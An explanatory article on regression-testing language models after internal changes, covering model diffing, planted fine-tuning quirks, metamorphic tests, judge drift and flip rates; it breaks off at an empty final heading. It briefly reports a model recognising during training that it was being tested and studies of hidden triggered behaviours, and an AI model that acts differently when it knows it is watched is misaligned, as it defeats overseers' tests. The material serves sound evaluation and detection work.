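# Testing a model's behaviour after changes to its internals that cannot be interpreted

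## What counts as a change inside a model, and why its effects are hard to read

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often change a model by training it further, compressing it to save money, moving it to other hardware or rewording its standing instructions. After each change, they need to know whether it still does what people relied on it to do. Engineers can answer much of that question for ordinary software by reading what changed, but a change to a language model is often a very long list of altered numbers, and nobody can yet tell from the list how the model will behave. Developers therefore run the old and new models on the same test cases and compare the results, which software engineers call regression testing.

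### The model as a function

In mathematical terms a language model is a function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Billions of numbers called weights, which training has set, fix the function completely. If θ stands for the weights and x for the input, the probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the input and the answer so far:

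p(y | x, θ) = p(y₁ | x, θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁, θ) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂, θ) × …

Between input and output the computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, the activations, into another, and the last one gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ. A formula called the softmax converts scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. When τ is near zero, the model almost always outputs the token with the highest score. Higher values make the text more varied.

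Users reach this function only through serving code, settings, hardware and usually a system prompt, which is text that the operator places ahead of the user's message. A *version* is one fixed combination of weights, serving code, settings and system prompt. The old version is the *baseline* and the new one is the *candidate*. A *regression* is a behaviour that was acceptable in the baseline and is worse in the candidate.

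### Kinds of change

Several common changes alter the weights themselves. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, W + BA, so the developer trains only a small fraction of the numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. In direct weight editing, a researcher computes an adjustment to selected weights that should alter one thing, such as a stored fact. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds nearly all of them slightly. Distillation trains another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the original and then replace it.

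Other changes leave every weight unchanged and alter only how the weights are used. New sampling code may pick tokens from the same probabilities by a different rule. A different graphics processor or compiler may add the same numbers in another order, and because computers round at each step, the sums can differ in their last digits. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists routing errors among such changes and gives an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Infrastructure bugs in 2025 degraded answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

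A new system prompt can matter as much as new training. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, which reports tests of adding a sentence that calls the model the owner and long-term maintainer of the code it is working on. On small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code into one shared function in under 10% of runs without the sentence and in about 75% with it.

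### Why the altered numbers do not predict behaviour

Version control records each change to a program's code as a "diff", a list of the lines removed and added. If a diff for an online shop lowers the threshold for free delivery from 100 to 50, a reviewer can see which customers this affects and which parts of the shop it cannot affect. Code review misses many mistakes, but the reviewer has the names in the code, a defined meaning for every line and some idea of which inputs will reach it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds that users of an ordinary software library get numbered versions, which they can test before deciding whether to adopt them, whereas the company behind a hosted language model can change it without issuing a new version number.

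The corresponding diff for a fine-tuned model would list millions or billions of changes, such as weight number 4,812,077,316 rising from 0.01373 to 0.01381. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes such differences as "not generally interpretable". The paper notes that reading the training data gives some idea of what may have changed, but that the data are often private or too large to work through.

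The effects of a change are hard to read partly because no weight has a separate function. Interpretability researchers, who study how models compute their answers, use the word *feature* for a concept that the activations represent, such as "this is a request for medical advice". A model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because only a few features are active on any one input. For example, three evenly spaced arrows of equal length, drawn from one point on a sheet of paper, can stand for three features that share two dimensions. If one arrow points due east, stretching the sheet from east to west changes all three arrows, even though the stretch is along a single dimension. The same thing happens in a model with thousands of dimensions, so an adjustment that helps with one feature disturbs others, and every feature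 depends on very many weights.

Effects also don't simply add up. Chauvin and colleagues write a weight change as θ + εh, where h is a direction in the space of all the weights and ε is the size of the step. For a very small step, the output probabilities shift by roughly ε·J(x)·h, where J(x) is a table of how strongly each probability responds to each weight on the prompt x. So even when the step is this small, the same weight change has a different effect on every prompt, and someone has to compute the effects prompt by prompt. For larger steps the approximation fails, and Chauvin and colleagues write that the effect "quickly becomes intractable".

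A small weight change can have a large effect when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score. Say "Yes" and "No" have scores of 8.00 and 7.99, with every other token far behind. A weight change that raises the score of "No" by 0.02 moves its probability at temperature 1 from about 49.8% to 50.2%, which no user would notice. At temperature zero, the same change turns "Yes" into "No" every time. The rest of the answer changes too, because the model continues from the word it has just produced. If the gap between the scores had been 5, the weight change would not have changed the output at temperature zero. The size of a weight change therefore doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect (Chauvin and colleagues use near-ties to detect hidden changes for this reason). *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in fine-tuning on a narrow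 subject, where the internal changes are often small, sparse and confined to a few places but cause large changes in behaviour, sometimes well outside the subject of the training data.

A system prompt is the exception, because it is written in plain language. Willison compared the prompts that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and found that the newer one no longer contained a passage about who was president of the United States. The sentence about code ownership is also easy to read, but nobody could have worked out the 75% figure from reading it, so Anthropic had to run the model.

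### Reading the changes with interpretability tools

Goel and colleagues tried to read weight changes directly by training a model to describe its own. They produced 4,760 small LoRA changes, each making the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained a second LoRA module, an adapter, on 4,660 of these changes so that a model with both a change and the adapter would answer the question "What topic were you trained on?", and kept the other 100 for testing. The adapter's answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale, while a guess based on the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The adapter's score stayed above 4.5 when the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character, a kind of trigger the adapter had not been trained on.

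That result is striking for a weight change, but each adapter handles only a narrow range of changes. A second adapter learned to summarise the news stories a model had been fine-tuned on, and Goel and colleagues report that an adapter trained for one of the two tasks is essentially useless for the other. A developer who does not know what kind of change to expect would not know which adapter to train.

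Most researchers compare activations instead. In *model diffing*, they feed the same text to two models and look for systematic differences in their internal representations. A preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), introduced the crosscoder, on which much of the later work builds. The crosscoder is based on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite one model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) compares versions of a model by taking a sparse autoencoder's dictionary from before fine-tuning, training it further, and seeing which features change.

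The procedure runs as follows. Researchers pass a text x through both models and record the activations at one layer, usually in the middle. An encoder converts the pair of recordings into a long list of feature strengths fⱼ(x), nearly all of them forced to zero. Two decoders, one per model, then try to rebuild the original activations from that shared list:

base model: h(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·dⱼ(base) + constant

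fine-tuned model: h′(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·dⱼ(tuned) + constant

Each feature j thus has two vectors, and their lengths show which model makes use of it. A common measure is the ratio

R = ‖dⱼ(tuned)‖ / (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(tuned)‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that it seems to exist only after fine-tuning. To find out what such a feature does, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. They also *steer* the model by adding the feature's vector to the activations as it generates text, and observe how its answers change.

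In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights, with the version tuned for conversation. They showed that the original training method, which penalises long vectors, can shrink a feature's base-model vector to zero even when the base model represents that feature. Most of the 3,176 features that appeared to be unique to the chat model were not. A different training rule, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch, largely removed the problem. The remaining chat-only features made sense, including several for refusing requests, one for questions about the model's own experiences, and one for false statements by the user.

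Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two models those features captured. They took the base model's activations, added what the crosscoder had learned about the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 59% of the gap in output probabilities over whole answers, and 78% over roughly the first nine tokens. They then added instead the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, which closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers than the learned features had. At least as much of what made the chat model behave like a chat model therefore lay in the part that the crosscoder could not describe.

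### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A simpler method gave more dramatic results later the same year. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning by running both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary, unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference over all the passages. They then translated the average difference into its nearest tokens and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary", and the steered model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

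The test covered 33 altered models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, each with a quirk that researchers had planted. An AI agent had to work out what each one had been fine-tuned on. It identified the broad aim in 91% of cases when it had the activation differences and five questions to the models, but in only 39% when it had fifty questions and no differences. Naming the general topic was often enough to pass, however, and the agent with the differences scored 4 or more out of 5 on only 30% of the models.

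These cases were also probably easy. Every training example in such a set shares one theme, and the model appears to overfit by carrying that theme into everything. When the researchers cancelled the average difference inside the fine-tuned model, it got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models they examined, better at predicting ordinary web text. Broad tuning for conversation left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces sharply, and with equal parts of each no agent reached an average grade above 2. But in two of the three models mixed in this way, the planted false beliefs weakened much less than the traces did, so a developer who saw no trace would have been wrong to conclude that little had changed. *Narrow Finetuning* warns that its planted cases are artificially strong compared with realistic training,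 since developers usually train on varied data.

### Results from 2026

A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with a limited number of active features, so it uses them for patterns that are frequent and common to both models and leaves out rare changes from narrow fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder addresses this by reserving most of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and by adding a training term that rewards those features for predicting the difference h′(x) − h(x). It recovered a relevant feature in all ten models tested with planted quirks (1 to 9 billion weights, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families), while the best earlier crosscoder in the comparison succeeded on six.

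Kassem and colleagues also ran a null test, comparing a Llama model of 8 billion weights with an identical copy. All the ratios R for the reserved features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method raised no false alarm. This is reassuring about the differences the tool reports but much less informative about those it misses, because a tool that finds no difference between identical models might also find none between models that differ. In the ten planted cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for and counted a success when they found it. The score did not cover whether the fine-tuning had changed anything else.

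Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the approach to models with different designs. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found features for assertions of American superiority in Llama and for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen. Steering with these features shifted the answers as expected. When they compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a DeepSeek model, they found a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text that they had not known to look for. This is the best argument for model diffing, since an ordinary test covers only what its author thought of. Developers have also begun to use model diffing. Anthropic used it in its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how the model came to recognise during training that it was being tested.

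Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features their method marked as belonging to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. When they retrained the crosscoder from other random starting points, the Communist Party feature came back every time, but the feature for American superiority appeared in only two runs out of three. They recommend screening first and verifying afterwards. They also report that in early trials the method had trouble comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, the comparison a developer shipping an update would most want. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, says in its summary that one comparison can surface thousands of unique features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to mix several meanings and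 are hard to interpret.

Researchers can look for unexpected differences between two versions of a model without examining their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two versions the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations and had another language model describe, group and summarise the differences between the answers. For two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this method found undocumented changes, which the researchers then checked by counting. For example, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. A second method, which used a sparse autoencoder to read the answers, did about equally well. But both methods missed the quirk planted in a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption almost never showed in answers to those prompts. Kempf and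 colleagues say their evaluation covers only the differences a method has found, and cannot establish whether it missed real ones.

None of these tools can show that nothing else in the model changed. A researcher can use steering to test whether a feature that changed affects refusals. But ruling out other changes means accounting for everything the tool did not flag, including at layers nobody examined and on texts nobody ran, and a crosscoder that leaves half the difference unexplained cannot do that. Model diffing gives a developer a list of suspected changes to investigate by running the model.

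### Regression suites, benchmarks and stress tests

A *regression suite* is a fixed set of test cases that a developer runs on every new version of a model, comparing the results with a baseline to find what has become worse. Chishti and colleagues organise their suite by the risks of a particular application and set a separate requirement for each group of cases, so that a gain in one group cannot hide a loss in another. In a small manual trial across several Claude models, they found that code for databases and logins held steady from one model to another while output in a strict data format often broke, a difference that a single overall score would have obscured.

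A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure how well a model does some kind of work and to compare it with other models. The results are usually summarised in one average. Suppose a candidate answers 820 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly where the baseline answered 800, an improvement of two percentage points. The candidate could have got 50 questions right that the baseline got wrong, and 30 wrong that the baseline got right. If those 30 all concern the dosage of medicines, a hospital will care about them much more than about the average. The same questions could serve as a regression suite if testers keep the baseline's answers and examine the new failures.

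A *stress test* runs a version under conditions deliberately harder or stranger than ordinary use, such as very long inputs, contradictory instructions or a user who is trying to make the model misbehave. Its purpose is to find where the version fails, and it needs no baseline. A failure it finds may well be an old one that nobody had noticed. After fixing the failure, a developer can add the case that exposed it to the regression suite to check whether the fault returns in later versions.

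## How a regression suite is built and scored

Two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that developers who run a standard benchmark on a coding agent often see the overall score move by a few points without knowing why. A regression suite instead tests particular behaviours that a new version has to keep. Suppose an online shop for household goods has an assistant that answers customers, looks up orders and can refund up to $100 without asking an employee. The shop wants to replace the assistant's language model, and ten test cases are enough to show how a developer would build and score a suite for the change.

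### Building the suite

The developer begins by listing what the assistant must keep doing. It has to refund customers who qualify, refuse those who don't, pass large claims to an employee, state the return rules correctly, respond decently to upset people and keep other customers' data private. The developer then turns each item into a case that a tester can mark as passed or failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, says that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on an answer. They could disagree about whether "the assistant is helpful", so the case should use a specific criterion such as "the assistant refunds $40".

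The suite needs cases in which the assistant should act and cases in which it should not. If every case were a valid refund claim, an assistant that refunded everyone would get full marks. The support queue and the record of past faults are good sources of cases, and Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a good start. Every failure that the shop has fixed also goes into the suite. For example, if the assistant once refunded a lamp long after the deadline because the customer claimed that an employee had promised a refund, that failure becomes case 2.

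| Case | Slice | What the customer writes | The answer passes if | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunds | Wants $40 back for a broken lamp bought 10 days ago | The database shows a $40 refund | Program |
| 2 | Refunds | Wants money back for a lamp bought 45 days ago, and says an employee promised it | The database shows no refund | Program |
| 3 | Refunds | Wants $400 back for a coffee machine that never worked | There is no refund, and an employee has the claim | Program |
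| 4 | Return rules | Asks how many days customers have to return an item, and wants only the number | The answer is "30" | Exact match |
| 5 | Return rules | Case 4 with a typing error | The answer is the same as in case 4 | Exact match between two answers |
| 6 | Complaints | Complains about a lamp, then sends the same complaint with "and it is smoking" added | The urgency rating does not fall | Program comparing two ratings |
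| 7 | Complaints | Says that flowers for a funeral never arrived | The assistant apologises and explains what happens next | Model judge |
| 8 | Complaints | Says that a lamp gave her an electric shock | The assistant tells her to stop using it and offers no diagnosis | Two employees |
| 9 | Order data | Asks for an order's status in JSON, a strict data format | The JSON is valid and the date is right | Program |
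| 10 | Order data | Asks for the address on a neighbour's order | An invented address, planted in the database, does not appear | Program |

The slices show the developer whether a lost point was a clumsy apology or a wrongful refund.

Next, the developer runs the baseline on every case and stores its full answers, what it did in the database, and the exact version and date. A case that the baseline already fails cannot reveal a regression, so it belongs on a separate list until someone fixes the fault. Anthropic therefore expects a regression suite to have a pass rate near 100%, while a test of new abilities should start with a low pass rate. Once the assistant reliably passes a test of a new ability, the team can move that test into the regression suite.

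The developer then freezes the suite, because if someone rewords case 7 between two runs, a different answer may come from the new wording and not from the new model. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes running the frozen suite whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or the underlying documents change. The framework is one engineer's proposal and includes no experiment. The developer can still add new cases, but has to run the baseline on each one before using it for comparison. If the suite stays the same for years, developers may end up tuning the assistant to its cases.

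Before running the candidate, the developer also decides what will count as a failure, because it is easy to find excuses for a bad answer afterwards. In Zhou's framework, the candidate's text must meet the same constraints as the baseline's but does not have to match it. A new apology in case 7 is fine if the answer still says what happens next. The shop might decide that any failure in the refund or order-data slice blocks the release, and that an employee reviews failures in the other two slices.

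### Three types of test in CheckList

Cases 4, 5 and 6 follow the three test types in CheckList, a method Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) set out in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took the idea from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. Their best-known examples come from a commercial Google service that labelled text as positive, negative or neutral.

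A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers. The researchers wrote the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and filled the gaps from word lists to produce sentences like "I didn't love the food". The service failed to label 76.4% of these sentences as negative. Case 4 is a test of this type.

An *invariance test* makes a change to the input that should not affect the output, then checks that the output stays the same. When the researchers swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, the service classified 20.8% of them differently. Case 5 is also an invariance test, with a typing error as the change.

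In a *directional expectation test*, a change to the input should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The researchers added phrases such as "You are lame." to the tweets, and the service's rating became clearly more positive in 34.6% of cases. In case 6, which tests urgency, mentioning smoke from a lamp should never make a complaint less urgent.

These services are long out of date, but the comparison with benchmark scores still matters. Two research models were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but both failed many of the simple negation templates. Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model. Those working without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, while those given CheckList's list of language skills and its templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people,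 but the difference is large. A list of skills seems to help because testers use it to check skills they would not have thought of.

Passing such tests proves little. The commercial services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

### Testing without a correct answer

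Someone had to know the return period to write case 4, but case 5 only requires two answers to agree. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. If f is the model and x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, a metamorphic relation has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

The left side describes how the inputs relate, such as x₂ being a paraphrase of x₁, and the right side describes how the outputs should then relate, such as being equal. If the left side holds and the right side does not, the test has exposed a fault, but it doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. Because the test doesn't need a correct answer for comparison, the developer can apply the relation to thousands of real customer messages that nobody has labelled, and a program can produce the variants.

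Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations from earlier papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, a Llama 3 model and Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 was given two sentences and answered that the second neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. After a paraphrase, it answered that the second did follow. Over about 561,000 tests, the relations failed 18% of the time on average.

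The researchers also had the correct answers to the original questions, so they could see what the relations missed. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held. In about another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed. So the relations caught only about a quarter of the wrong original answers, since a model that misunderstands a question often misunderstands its paraphrase in the same way. If the candidate tells the shop's customers that they have 60 days, whether or not the question contains a typing error, it passes case 5, and only case 4 catches the mistake. But about 11% of the tests found a fault that an ordinary test would have missed, because the original answer was right.

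False alarms are the other weakness. Cho and colleagues checked 937 of the failures by hand and traced most of the false alarms to limits of the method. For example, an automatic paraphrase may change a sentence's meaning, and then the two answers should differ.

### Alteron

Metamorphic tests usually examine one model at a time. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, turned them into a regression suite. Their tool takes labelled examples, applies ten relations to them by fixed rules, and stores the resulting pairs with a digital fingerprint that would expose any later alteration. It runs the baseline on all the pairs and keeps a snapshot of the results. When a candidate arrives, the tool runs it on the same pairs and calculates, for each relation,

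Δ = pass rate of the candidate − pass rate of the baseline

The tool counts only pairs whose original example both versions label correctly. Otherwise, a change in the candidate's overall accuracy on the task could distort the comparison. This restriction also excludes negative flips on the original examples (those the baseline got right and the candidate gets wrong), so the tool reports the change in ordinary accuracy separately. If Δ falls below a set threshold, the tool flags a regression. Each relation's severity level determines whether the flag blocks the release or only produces a warning.

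In the pilot, the researchers retrained one classifier, distilled the result into a smaller model and then quantised that model to 8 bits. Across these three updates, 16 of 81 comparisons produced a flag, and 11 of those blocked the release. Distillation caused the most flags and quantisation only one. Every flag came from general changes to the text, such as extra spaces, capital letters or typing errors, and none from the relations written for a particular task.

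The most striking case was a classifier that labelled how two sentences were related. Retraining raised its accuracy from 46.5% to 72.6%. But among 7,513 examples that both versions labelled correctly, the share that kept the same label when extra spaces were inserted fell from 69.1% to 44.7%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this decline. However, the original classifier was right less than half the time when choosing between three labels, so this retraining changed far more than a typical product update would.

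Alteron's design suits classifiers, which return one label that a program can compare. Hossain and colleagues tested only BERT-type models, which are far smaller than today's chat models and do not hold conversations. Their procedure of replacing the snapshot after each accepted release can also miss a gradual decline, a weakness that any regression suite can share. If the threshold is a loss of five percentage points and each of five releases loses three, every release passes but the product loses fifteen points in total. Keeping an older baseline alongside the latest one would reveal the decline.

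### How scoring rules fail

Exact-match scoring takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. For example, the candidate fails case 4 if it answers "30 days" instead of "30", even though the difference wouldn't matter to a customer. A looser rule that accepts any answer containing "30" would wrongly pass "not 30 days but 60".

A program can check what an assistant has done instead of what it has written. In Anthropic's example, when an agent says it has booked a flight, the test should look for the reservation in the database. Cases 1 to 3 work this way, because an assistant might promise a refund and never issue it. But the program's verdict depends on its author's assumptions. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, some tasks asked for a script without naming the file, but the test looked for it in one particular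 place. In another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Developers should therefore read the answer behind a surprising failure before blaming the model.

Human raters can handle cases such as the electric shock, where many different answers are acceptable and a bad one could be dangerous. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examines two sets of human judgments, one with a kappa of 0.920 and the other 0.562. If the shop's employees agree as little as the raters in the second set, an apparent regression in case 8 may only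 mean that a different employee rated the answer.

A model judge is another language model that reads the answer and applies written criteria. It costs much less than a person and can grade free text, which is why case 7 uses one. However, its verdicts can be biased by things unrelated to quality. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Meaningless padding also changed some verdicts. A developer who has a judge compare the baseline's and the candidate's answers should therefore run each comparison in both orders. Taking a majority vote from the same judge hardly helps, because it tends to repeat its errors. For the smallest model in the study, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy on a hard set of comparisons only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

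### When the judge itself changes

If the company behind a model judge updates it between the run on the baseline and the run on the candidate, the scores may differ even though the shop's assistant is no better or worse. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured this by giving the same machine-learning research proposals to old and new versions of three judges. They describe a judge's score for a text x as

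s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) stands for the judge's assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight it gives each one, and b for its general leniency. The function g converts the total into the reported score. An update can change any of these. If only b changes, the ranking stays the same and the developer can correct the scores. If w changes, some texts swap places in the ranking, and correcting the old scores cannot recover the new order, so the developer has to score everything again. If g becomes flat, very different texts receive the same score and the judge is useless for that task.

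All three updates changed the scores. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially built examples, but on ordinary ones the difference was too small to be certain. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed compared with version 3.1. It was still reading the proposals, since it wrote specific comments on each and could list their defects. Its scores for a set of code reviews did not bunch on one value in this way, so a judge that works for one task may fail on another.

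The shop can avoid the simplest error by having one version of the judge score both sets of answers, because the developer stored the baseline answers. Even then, a judge with Mistral-Small 3.2's problem would give nearly every answer the same score and so report almost no regressions. Zhang and Yang recommend first testing a new judge on about 200 calls with examples of known quality.

Companies that continuously score live conversations face a harder version of the problem, because both the product and the judge may change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of old answers that people have already rated, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Changes to the product cannot affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. In 60 runs in which the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the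 change every time and never attributed it to the product. A switch to a stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify, because it also set off the alarm meant for the product. The method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. Its success depends on the fixed set resembling what the judge now has to score.

A judge can also become inaccurate without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) includes in "judge drift" cases where the product's rules or its customers' questions change and the judge's instructions no longer fit. For example, if the shop extends its return period to 60 days, a judge with the old rules will mark correct answers as wrong.

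### From a failed case to a failed version

In ordinary software, one failed regression test usually means that someone has introduced a bug. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) argue in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that this does not hold for language models. In their case study, they used four prompts to test how well five OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, released in 2022 and 2023, labelled 1,000 web comments and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or not. They treated each pair of models as a possible update and found that accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update.

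Their first reason concerns what counts as correct. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong, and this nearly always happened to at least some predictions even when overall accuracy improved. Blocking a release for each one would mean never releasing anything. But the overall average hides too much: 90% of the regressions on the GitHub set affected toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of it. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing whole slices and declaring a failure when a slice's score falls by more than a set amount. Their own data make the case against averages even better than they do. Only 41 of the 1,000 web comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have been 95.9% accurate, ahead of every model and prompt in the study. (They report similar results with F1, a measure on which such a program would do badly.)

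Their second reason is that the effect of an update depends on the prompt. When one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced another, accuracy on the web comments fell from 77% to 67% with a simple instruction, but rose from 73% to 77% with a prompt that included two examples. A developer has to track the prompt and the model together, because the best prompt for the old model may not be the best for the new one.

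The third reason is that a language model can give different answers to the same input, sometimes even at temperature zero, so a case may pass one day and fail the next with no change in between. Running each case several times helps, but then the rule needs a minimum number of passes. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three runs in a row only about 42% of the time.

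These arguments count against the shop's plan to block the release after any failure in the refund slice. The plan is still reasonable where a single error costs money or exposes someone's address, but it will produce false alarms. For complaints, a threshold for the whole slice makes more sense, but not with only three cases, because one failure lowers the pass rate by 33 percentage points. A real suite would need many more cases in each slice.

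The supply-chain study by Chishti and colleagues shows how a company might write such rules. In its example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests on database work, produce valid JSON every time and commit no security violations. Any breach blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. In the trial behind the proposal, the researchers entered only 25 prompts by hand into the public web interface of seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. The models ranged from the small Haiku 3.5 to the large Opus 4.6, so some of the differences were between products rather than the effects of an update. The web interface also did not show exact version numbers, and the researchers chose their thresholds by intuition.

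Chishti and colleagues did find failures that a software team would care about. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that a receiving program might not expect. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect that the service had changed without notice. But identical prompts also gave different results within the same trial, so a single failure on the second day is weak evidence of an update.

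## Comparing two versions answer by answer

Suppose a developer runs a baseline and a candidate on the same 1,000 test items, each with one correct answer, and both versions score 85%. Judging by the score, nothing has changed. But the developer has kept every answer and can count how often each version was right:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 790 | 60 |
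| **Baseline wrong** | 60 | 90 |

The candidate lost 60 correct answers and gained 60 others, so the average score did not change. The gains do not help a customer who relied on one of the lost answers.

### Flip rates

Let aᵢ be the baseline's answer to item i, bᵢ the candidate's answer, yᵢ the correct answer and N the number of items. A *negative flip* is an item that the baseline answers correctly and the candidate answers wrongly. A *positive flip* is the reverse.

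negative flip rate (NFR) = (items where aᵢ = yᵢ and bᵢ ≠ yᵢ) / N = 60/1,000 = 6%

positive flip rate (PFR) = (items where aᵢ ≠ yᵢ and bᵢ = yᵢ) / N = 60/1,000 = 6%

The difference between the two rates is the change in accuracy, and their sum is the share of items on which correctness changed:

accuracy of candidate − accuracy of baseline = PFR − NFR = 0

changed correctness = PFR + NFR = 12%

If both versions score 85%, the negative flip rate can be anywhere from 0 to 15%, because any number of the candidate's 150 errors could be new. In this example, 60 of them (40%) are new.

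These figures leave out changes among the 90 items that both versions got wrong. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, the baseline might say 60 days and the candidate 90. Correctness has not changed, but the customer hears something different. Suppose the wrong answers differ on 40 of the 90 items. Then

disagreement = (items where aᵢ ≠ bᵢ) / N = (60 + 60 + 40)/1,000 = 16%

Researchers disagree about whether those 40 matter. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue that they do, because users learn to work around a model's usual mistakes and a new mistake upsets the routine. They therefore count every item on which the candidate is wrong and differs from the baseline, which gives (60 + 40)/1,000 = 10% in this example. (How many flips would appear if the developer simply ran the same version twice is a separate question, about noise.)

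### Measuring and reducing flips

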